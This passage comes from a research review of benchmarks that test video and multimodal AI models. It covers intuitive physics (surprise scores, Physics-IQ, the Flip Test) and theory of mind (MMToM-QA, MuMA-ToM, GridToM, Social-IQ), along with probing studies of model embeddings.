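The models' scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues tried up to a dozen settings for most models and reported the best result. In a separate test, V-JEPA 2 scored only 52%. A year later, *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a video model of the same name, which scored 56.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is from 2025, so it's a poor guide to how current multimodal models, which are much stronger, would do.

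Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) ran the separate test as part of an experiment on training data, described in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50%, so video from a child's viewpoint wasn't enough, and neither was the more than a million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2. They suggest adding records of the child's own movements, another modality, but didn't test this.

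### What the surprise score measures

A model's prediction can be wrong for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests this with simulated videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The physically impossible videos are those in which it falls through the platform or stops at the opening.

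V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so it was higher for the impossible event over the opening but for the possible one over the platform. A test that used only openings would have suggested that the model understands support. A model that reacts only to the type of motion would score 50% across the two settings, which may be one reason scores on IntPhys 2 are so close to chance. The original IntPhys has the same four-video design, so a preference for one type of motion can't explain V-JEPA's 98% score there.

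Hristov and colleagues also classified a clip as impossible if its error exceeded a fixed threshold. This rule misclassified about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of the sphere stopping on the platform. In a different set of videos, repeating a single frame throughout a clip usually raised the error, even though this removed all motion. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error.

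A model's surprise can correctly identify an impossible video even when it comes from the wrong part of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, then compared the surprise there with the average over the whole video. For a partly trained V-JEPA tested on 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. Of the 66 pairs that the whole-video average got right, 19 had less surprise at the marked place for the impossible video than for the possible one.

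By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, so the problem seems smaller for fully trained models. But they agreed just as often before any training, so agreement doesn't show that a model understands the event.

### Questions with opposite answers

Multimodal language models can answer questions directly, but they can often guess the answer from the wording. For example, a model asked whether a ball near the edge of a table falls could say yes without using the video, because people rarely film a ball that stays on the table. This shortcut is an easier version of the one that the planted serial numbers gave CLIP.

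MVPBench, a benchmark on Meta's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning, blocks this shortcut with minimal video pairs, which are two nearly identical clips with the same question but opposite answers. The question might be "Does the ball fall?", where the ball rolls off the table in one clip and stops just short of the edge in the other. The model has to answer correctly for both clips to score.

If a model answers a fraction p of individual clips correctly and its errors are independent, it gets both clips right in p² of the pairs. Random yes-or-no answers would therefore score 25% on pairs, and a model with 70% accuracy on single clips would score 49%. A model that ignores the video gives both clips in a pair the same answer, so it gets half the single clips right but scores zero on pairs.

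Punzo and colleagues used minimal pairs to test probes on frozen features from video models without language. They point out that most such models can't take a written question. Connecting one to a language model would require further training, and the score would no longer depend only on what the video features contain. A high pair score for a probe therefore shows that the features contain enough information to tell the clips apart, but not that a multimodal model would use that information to answer in words.

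CausalVQA, another benchmark on Meta's leaderboard, asks five types of question about real scenes: counterfactual, hypothetical, anticipation, planning and descriptive. For a clip of the ball, a counterfactual question might be "Would the ball have fallen if the cat hadn't nudged it?", and a descriptive one might be "What did the cat touch?" A model that gets the descriptive questions right but the counterfactual ones wrong probably has trouble reasoning about causes, while one that gets both wrong may have misread the video.

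### Continuing a filmed experiment

Video generators can make realistic footage of physically impossible events. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) tests their grasp of physics by having them continue films of real experiments. In one, a row of dominoes falls, either as usual or with a rubber duck in the middle. In another, somebody drops a kettlebell or a piece of paper onto a pillow. The benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model gets three seconds of film and generates the next five. Image-based models get a single frame and a written description instead.

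Much of the score depends on whether things move in the right places. If the real ball and the generated ball each pass through 100 small patches of the picture, and 60 of those patches are the same, the overlap is 60 divided by the 140 patches that either ball passes through, or 0.43. Similar measures account for when the movement happens and how much movement there is.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) corrects problems with the original Physics-IQ, including ambiguous prompts and spurious movement in the reference videos. It revised 57.6% of the samples, which reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs among six models. Comparing a generated video with a single reference video can still penalise a different but equally possible outcome, such as a pillow creasing in another way.

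The highest scores on the corrected benchmark rose during 2026:

| Model | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| Wan2.2-5B | 21.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 39.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 40.4 |
| PhiZero | 41.2 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |

The figure for LingBot-Video comes from *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The last figure, from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), was the highest among 17 models in September.

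In these tests, a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In one of Wan2.2-5B's videos, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck and the duck doesn't react. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) found several kinds of failure across six models. Some models often failed to start the event that the opening implied, and others started it much too late. Even when the timing was plausible, the motion could be physically wrong.

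Other modalities seem to help with this task. PhiZero first predicts a short code for how the scene will change, then generates the video from that code. Without simulated clips in its training data, its score fell from 41.2 to 37.7. StrucPhysVideo's captions, which focus on the physics of a scene, raised the scores of two existing models more than ordinary captions did. These gains are in video prediction and don't show that the models represent text, video and simulation in the same way.

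### Small changes that reverse the outcome

A generator could score fairly well on Physics-IQ by showing whatever usually happens. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with pairs of nearly identical first frames that lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box sits on the edge of a table, just far enough out to fall in one frame and not quite far enough in the other. The generator makes a video from each frame, and two Gemini models classify the outcome of each video. The generator gets credit for the pair only if both Gemini models identify the right outcome in both videos.

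The test has 300 pairs of frames, half of them simulated. Luo and colleagues call the other 150 pairs real, but only 59 of the 300 frames in those pairs come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

The best of 11 video generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones right, for an average of 18.3%. Random guessing would score 25%. The models did worse than this because they usually generated the same outcome for both frames, which always gets the pair wrong. Among videos clear enough to judge, this happened in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. The models therefore scored low more because their predictions didn't respond to the change than because they predicted the opposite of what happens.

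A model could also pass by reacting to any small change, so Luo and colleagues moved the box in equal steps, only one of which made it fall. The generators changed their outcome about as often on the other steps as on the decisive one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the others.

Four generators have published scores on both this test and Physics-IQ Verified:

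| Model | Physics-IQ Verified score | Flip Test pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-Video | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 39.5 | 13.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 32.2 | 14.0 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 | 10.7 |

The model that scored best on the first test scored worst on the second. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and LingBot-Video lost some points because its videos were unclear. But drawing motion in roughly the right place is evidently a different skill from predicting which of two things will happen.

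### One picture, answered in words or in video

The Flip Test is also the closest thing to a comparison of the same physical problem in different formats. Luo and colleagues gave the real frames to Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal language model, and had it answer in three ways:

| Method | Real pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 |
| Best video generator | 31.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly | 87.3 |
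| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | 93.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring and then running a physics engine | over 91 |

The frames contain enough information to predict the outcome. In a finer test with 480 simulated frames, the direct answers were 74.2% correct, where guessing would score 50%. At the positions closest to the tipping point, they were no better than guesses. Measuring the picture with code raised accuracy to over 99%. Running the physics engine as well changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so the hard part of these problems is finding out exactly where things are, and the physics is simple once a model has those positions.

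The generators and Gemini 4 Argon are different networks with different training, so this comparison doesn't show that knowledge is separate for text and video within one model. Every model also received the same picture, so the comparison changes only the form of the answer.

A second experiment comes closer, because it kept the generator and changed the prompt. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's average rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Only one judge had to approve these videos, which slightly overstates the improvement but can't account for most of it. The model can evidently turn a phrase like "the box falls" into a video of a falling box, but it mostly can't work out from the picture that the box will fall. For a shared latent space, this means that a good link between words and videos of outcomes is not enough, because the model must also predict the right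 outcome from the present state.

No published study seems to give one model the same physical problem as text, images and simulator state. For a ball about to roll off a table, researchers could state the table's height and the ball's speed in a sentence, show a video of the ball rolling up to the edge, or list its position and velocity, then ask where it will land. If the model is less accurate with the video than with the sentence, its knowledge may be tied to text, or it may have misjudged the speed. Asking the model to estimate the height and speed from the video first would help separate these explanations.

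Equal accuracy across formats wouldn't prove that the knowledge is shared, because a model could have learned the same rule separately for each format. A better test would be to teach the model something new in one format and look for it in another. For example, researchers could train it on simulator logs from a world with half the normal gravity, then check whether objects also fall more slowly in its video predictions for that world.

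### Other explanations of failure

Poor perception explains many of the errors. On the Flip Test's simulated frames, using code to measure the picture eliminated nearly all of Gemini 4 Argon's mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives further evidence of weak perception, with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and models often get wrong. The questions aren't mainly about physics, but a model that can't locate an object will also get the physics wrong.

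Some failures on video could be explained by the small number of frames a model processes. V-JEPA processes 16 frames at a time, and the clips in IntPhys 2 last about ten seconds. If the frames are spread over the whole clip, the gaps between them are more than 0.6 seconds, longer than the ball's fall. If they are sampled at 30 frames per second, they show the fall well but cover only about half a second, so the model has no record of an object that disappeared earlier. Garrido and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind caused most of V-JEPA's failures on collisions, gravity and solidity. These limits can't explain the Flip Test results, because a single frame was enough for that test.

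A model might also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran video generators backwards from real clips towards the noise that would have produced them. They trained linear probes on the generators' internal states during this process to tell possible events from impossible ones. On IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81% for one generator, Wan-1.3B, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. The same kind of probe scored 50% on the compressed video that the generators take as input, so the generators' networks must have made the distinction easier for a linear probe to detect.

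This is evidence that generators contain information about physics that their videos don't always reflect. But the probes had access to the whole clip, including the impossible event. Recognising that a box has floated in mid-air is easier than working out from the first frame that it should fall. The information may also be harder to find in more realistic scenes. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2, which isn't a generator, and it scored only 58% on IntPhys 2.

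Guessable questions, by contrast, make models look better than they are. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on more than 3,300 problems that combine video and text and require a numerical answer. They found that the models relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video and text. A model that has memorised 9.8 metres per second squared, for instance, could give the right acceleration for a falling ball without using the video.

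Public benchmarks can also become training targets. A 2025 competition used Physics-IQ, and at least one entrant optimised videos directly for it, so some of the later improvement may not carry over to other scenes. Bordes and colleagues keep the answers to 344 of the IntPhys 2 videos private for this reason. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on those, compared with 57.5% on the public ones, and people scored 92.4%. There is no sign that contamination inflated its public score, though a score so close to chance leaves little room for inflation.

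## Tests of social reasoning in multimodal models

Suppose Anna leaves a ball on the table and goes out, and the cat knocks it onto the floor. When she comes back for the ball, she will look on the table. If she had been watching from the hallway when it fell, she would look on the floor. Every object can be in the same place in both cases, so a log of positions and velocities isn't enough to predict where she will go. A latent state that predicts people has to include what each person believes and wants.

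Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's mental states *theory of mind*. A sentence can state that Anna thinks the ball is still on the table. A video can only imply this, by showing that she was out of the room when the ball was moved. A clip that starts when she returns shows where the ball is but lacks the evidence needed to infer her belief.

### Simulated households

A simulator can record what each character has seen as well as where everything is. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 134 videos of a person searching for everyday objects, made in a household simulator called VirtualHome. The simulator logged the person's goal and beliefs, and GPT-4 turned part of this record into a written description. The test has 600 questions, each with two possible answers.

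In one question, the text says that a wine glass is on the kitchen table, a cupcake is in the microwave, and Emily opened and closed one cabinet, then headed for another. Only the video shows her walking past the wine glass without picking it up. The question is whether she is looking for the cupcake or the wine glass. The cupcake is more likely because she ignored a glass in plain view, though the text alone gives a strong hint.

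Overall accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, was:

| | Text only (%) | Video only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5 | 68.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, or GPT-4V where there is video | 48.0 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| BIP-ALM, using LLaMA 2 | 70.5 | 61.2 | 76.7 |

Adding video to text helped both people and BIP-ALM, Jin and colleagues' own method, mainly on questions about goals. On those, people improved from 74.0% to 88.5% and BIP-ALM from 58.7% to 73.3%. On questions about beliefs, people improved by 6.5 points and BIP-ALM got slightly worse.

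GPT-4 made systematic mistakes on the text. When a person was about to open a container, GPT-4 correctly judged what the person expected to find in 97% of cases where the object was there and 12% of cases where it wasn't. A model that reported the real contents would have a similar pattern. When someone closed a container without taking anything, GPT-4 almost always chose an object inside it as the person's goal, and was right only 2.7% of the time.

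### A shared description instead of a shared vector space

BIP-ALM first converts the video and text into the same symbolic form. A vision system lists the objects in each frame and their relations, and GPT-4 does the same for the text, producing statements such as In(cupcake, microwave). BIP-ALM then merges the two lists, matches the actions in the video to those in the text, and updates the merged list after each action.

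It then works backwards from the actions to the goal, a method called Bayesian inverse planning. If two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the odds between them are roughly

odds = ∏ₜ π(a(t) | g₁, b₁(t)) / π(a(t) | g₂, b₂(t))

where g is a goal, b(t) is a belief at time t, and π is the probability that a person with that goal and belief would take action a(t). A language model estimates π. Suppose someone who wants a wine glass would walk past one 5% of the time, and someone who wants a cupcake would do so 50% of the time. Seeing Emily walk past the glass then makes the cupcake ten times more likely.

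A list of symbolic facts is an alternative to a learned vector space. Researchers can read the list to find out which fact was wrong, and the method still works if one channel is missing. But someone has to choose the vocabulary, and whatever doesn't fit it is lost. Jin and colleagues note that some of their questions depend on the path a person takes and the direction they face, which the symbols don't capture.

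*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye et al., 2024) extended the approach to two characters and split the information between video and conversation. In one episode, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him it is in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows him opening the cabinet and not finding it. The question is whether Jessica was helping him, hindering him or indifferent, assuming she knew what was in the cabinet. She was hindering him, but only the video shows that her advice was wrong. The main results include only scores with both video and conversation, so they don't show how often both are necessary.

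The test has 900 questions, and people scored 93.5% on a random sample of 90 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best multimodal model at the time, scored 56.4% on the full test, and Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP, scored 76.6%. LIMP uses ordinary sentences in place of symbols, so a language model can use the text to fill gaps in the information from the video, and the reverse. For example, if the vision model's output is only that someone "grabs some object", the language model may be able to tell from the text that the object was juice. Filling gaps this way raised the accuracy of the recovered actions from 54.4% to 86.6%.

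Most of LIMP's advantage came from its model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions, rather than from fusing the channels. LIMP scored 55.3% without inverse planning, and GPT-4o scored only 53.2% when it received the true actions.

### Newer models and separate records for each character

The most recent scores on both tests are in Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*:

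| | MuMA-ToM (%) | MMToM-QA, beliefs (%) | MMToM-QA, goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 85.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

Models stronger than GPT-5.4 now exist and may do better when asked directly. The PIP-ToM method keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did and heard. Liao and colleagues, who introduced the method, tested this feature on 50 stories in which an object could move without a character noticing. With or without the separate records, the method always identified the object's true location. But when the character had missed the move, it identified the character's belief 99% of the time with the records and 22% without them. A single embedding of a scene could have the same problem, because it could represent every object's location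 without representing which characters know it.

These high scores mainly reflect reasoning from a written account. PIP-ToM starts from a list of events that another system extracted from the video and text. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also converted both tests to text before comparing methods, and their GPT-4o scores match those in the table above. Their own method uses a language model to choose which beliefs and goals to include in the inverse planning, and it scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM. Liao and colleagues also list a text-only method, PDDL-Mind, that scored about 88% on each test.

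*MindZero* (2026) describes a compromise between explicit inference and a learned representation. It trains a multimodal model to propose a person's beliefs and goals, and rewards proposals that make the person's observed actions likely. The trained model can then infer beliefs and goals without running the full calculation each time.

### Answers that follow from typical behaviour

GPT-5.4's 98% score on MMToM-QA's belief questions is less impressive than it looks. In 200 of the 300 questions, a person is about to open a container, and the correct answer is always that they think the object they want is inside. A model could answer all 200 correctly by assuming that people open containers where they expect to find what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but a model can apply it without keeping track of what the person has seen.

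Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used minimal pairs to block such rules. In their dataset, GridToM, two characters move around a simple map with three rooms. In one story of each pair, a closed door prevents the main character from seeing a change, so she has a false belief. In the other, the door is open and her belief is true. Random answers would get both stories right 25% of the time:

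| | Text only (%) | Video only (%) | Both channels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.6 | 84.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

With both channels, GPT-4o was right about every false belief but only 6.2% of the true ones, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only false beliefs. It evidently treated the character as mistaken almost regardless of the door. Li and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on patterns from false-belief tests, which is plausible because the classic stories are about a character who misses something.

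Adding video to the text made GPT-4o perform slightly worse, but it received only seven frames per story. These results are from 2025, and newer models may not make the same mistake.

### Filmed interactions

Simulated tests have known answers, but their scenes are simple. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) names household settings and synthetic video as the main limitations of multimodal tests. Filmed interactions are more realistic, but they usually come with no record of what the people in them believed.

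Social-IQ 2.0 has questions about real interactions, such as why an audience is laughing, with four possible answers each. Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Caption*, tested models on 943 of these questions, about 145 one-minute videos. The models received one frame per second and no sound, with or without a transcript:

| | Transcript only (%) | Video only (%) | Video and transcript (%) |
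|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, a language model | 64.6 | – | – |
| LongVA | – | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | – | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 79.2 | 82.1 |

A small language model with no access to the video closes most of the gap between guessing (25%) and human accuracy (about 85%). LongVA and Qwen2-VL are both built on versions of that model, so comparing them with it gives a rough measure of what video adds. LongVA gained 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and Qwen2-VL gained 7.4. Part of Qwen2-VL's gain could come from its additional training, which included text as well as images. There are no transcript-only scores for GPT-4o or Gemini, so we can't tell how much they gained from video.

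Gemini's 79.2% without a transcript may overstate how well it interprets gestures and expressions, because some answers may be guessable from the questions and options alone. Mathur and colleagues did not test the models with only that text. *VEGAS* (2025) notes that few studies have addressed this language shortcut in Social-IQ. DeSIQ, one of those few, replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that a model couldn't find the right answer just by recognising how correct answers tend to sound.

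*Social Genome* (2025) looks beyond a model's final answer and examines whether its written reasoning refers to the relevant visual, verbal and vocal cues. Another test, MoMentS, uses short films with longer stories. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that models did worse than people on MoMentS.

*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) tested two ways of prompting models on MoMentS. Asking Gemini 3.0 Flash to describe what it saw, then the situation, then the relevant social norms raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. Asking for a structured list of objects and relationships raised its accuracy by 3.7 points but made little difference to most other models. Such lists may be less useful for understanding filmed conversations than for searching kitchen cabinets.

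*EgoToM* (2025) uses five-minute clips from head-mounted cameras, with questions about the wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. A language model wrote the questions and answers from people's descriptions of the footage, so the "correct" belief is inferred from what the wearer did. A model could therefore score well by making the same assumptions about typical behaviour as the model that wrote the answers.

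### Evidence from embeddings

Few studies have examined the embeddings behind these answers. The most direct comparison of video and text is by Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. They showed people sets of three short clips of two-person interactions and asked which was the odd one out. From 49,484 such choices about 250 clips, they worked out which interactions people consider similar, then tested how well distances between embeddings predicted this for 50 held-out clips:

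| Embeddings | Variance in human similarity explained (%) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, before fine-tuning | 5.8 |
| X3D-M, the best existing video encoder | 12.4 |
| Captions, best text encoder | 13.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned to match caption embeddings | 12.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned on human choices | 16.5 |
| Most that noise in the human data allows | 21.3 |

Garcia and Isik conclude that existing video encoders miss social structure that captions express. Their conclusion is fairly convincing for V-JEPA 2.1, but the one-point difference between X3D-M and the captions is weak evidence with only 50 clips.

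Fine-tuning the video encoder to match captions roughly doubled its fit to human judgments, but fine-tuning it directly on human choices worked better and explained some variation in the judgments that the captions did not. Text is therefore a useful target for learning about social events from video, but it leaves out some of what people notice.

The fine-tuning used only 200 clips and changed less than 2% of the encoder's weights, so the original encoder probably already contained much of the relevant information but gave it little weight. On videos of geometric shapes that move as if they were interacting, a simple classifier using the fine-tuned encoder's features identified the relationship 81% of the time, up from 55% and close to the rate at which people agree with each other. These tests cover broad relationships and do not cover what a particular person believes.

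Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different places in the input, in two multimodal models. Probes on many of the heads could distinguish correct from incorrect statements about the main character's belief. Shifting the heads' outputs in the direction the probes had found raised the share of GridToM pairs answered correctly from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL. This suggests that the models use the information the probes found, although LLaVA-NeXT-Video still scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

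*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on EgoToM. The heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones were in the middle layers, and the distinction weakened towards the output, much as the distinction between possible and impossible events did in V-JEPA 2. However, the probes compared different answers to the same video, so they could have relied partly on the answers' wording.

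No published study seems to have tested whether a model represents a character's belief in the same way for text and video. GridToM has the necessary material because it includes the same stories in both forms. Researchers could train a probe to identify the character's belief from the text, then apply it unchanged to the video. Success on both true and false beliefs would be much better evidence of a shared social representation than similar accuracy on questions about the text and the video.

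### Predicting how people will respond

A social world model in the narrow sense predicts how someone will respond to an action such as an offer or a question. *Social World Models* (2025) builds one for language models. The method converts a story or conversation into an explicit record of each character's mental state, actions and observations. Adding this record improved answers in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. In simulated social interactions, an agent that predicted the next social state before choosing its response also did better in most pairings. The method uses only text, so it provides no evidence about combining text with video.

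Better performance doesn't show that a model predicted people's responses accurately. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) reviewed 113 works and checked how each tested its model. In the main experiments of only nine, a system or researcher chose an action and measured a real person's response. Only two of those nine also properly tested a prediction of the response, one in a tutoring game and one on people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment. The review doesn't cover the whole field, and it may have missed other positive cases, since both of these turned up only in a targeted search.

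Recorded conversations can't easily fill this gap. Negotiators may make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model could learn that concessions come before agreement without learning whether a concession would help. Jiang and Wang propose recording the model's predictions for both a concession and a restated offer, then choosing between the two at random. The model would have to predict acceptance better than two baselines, one that ignores the choice of message and one that ignores the conversation so far.
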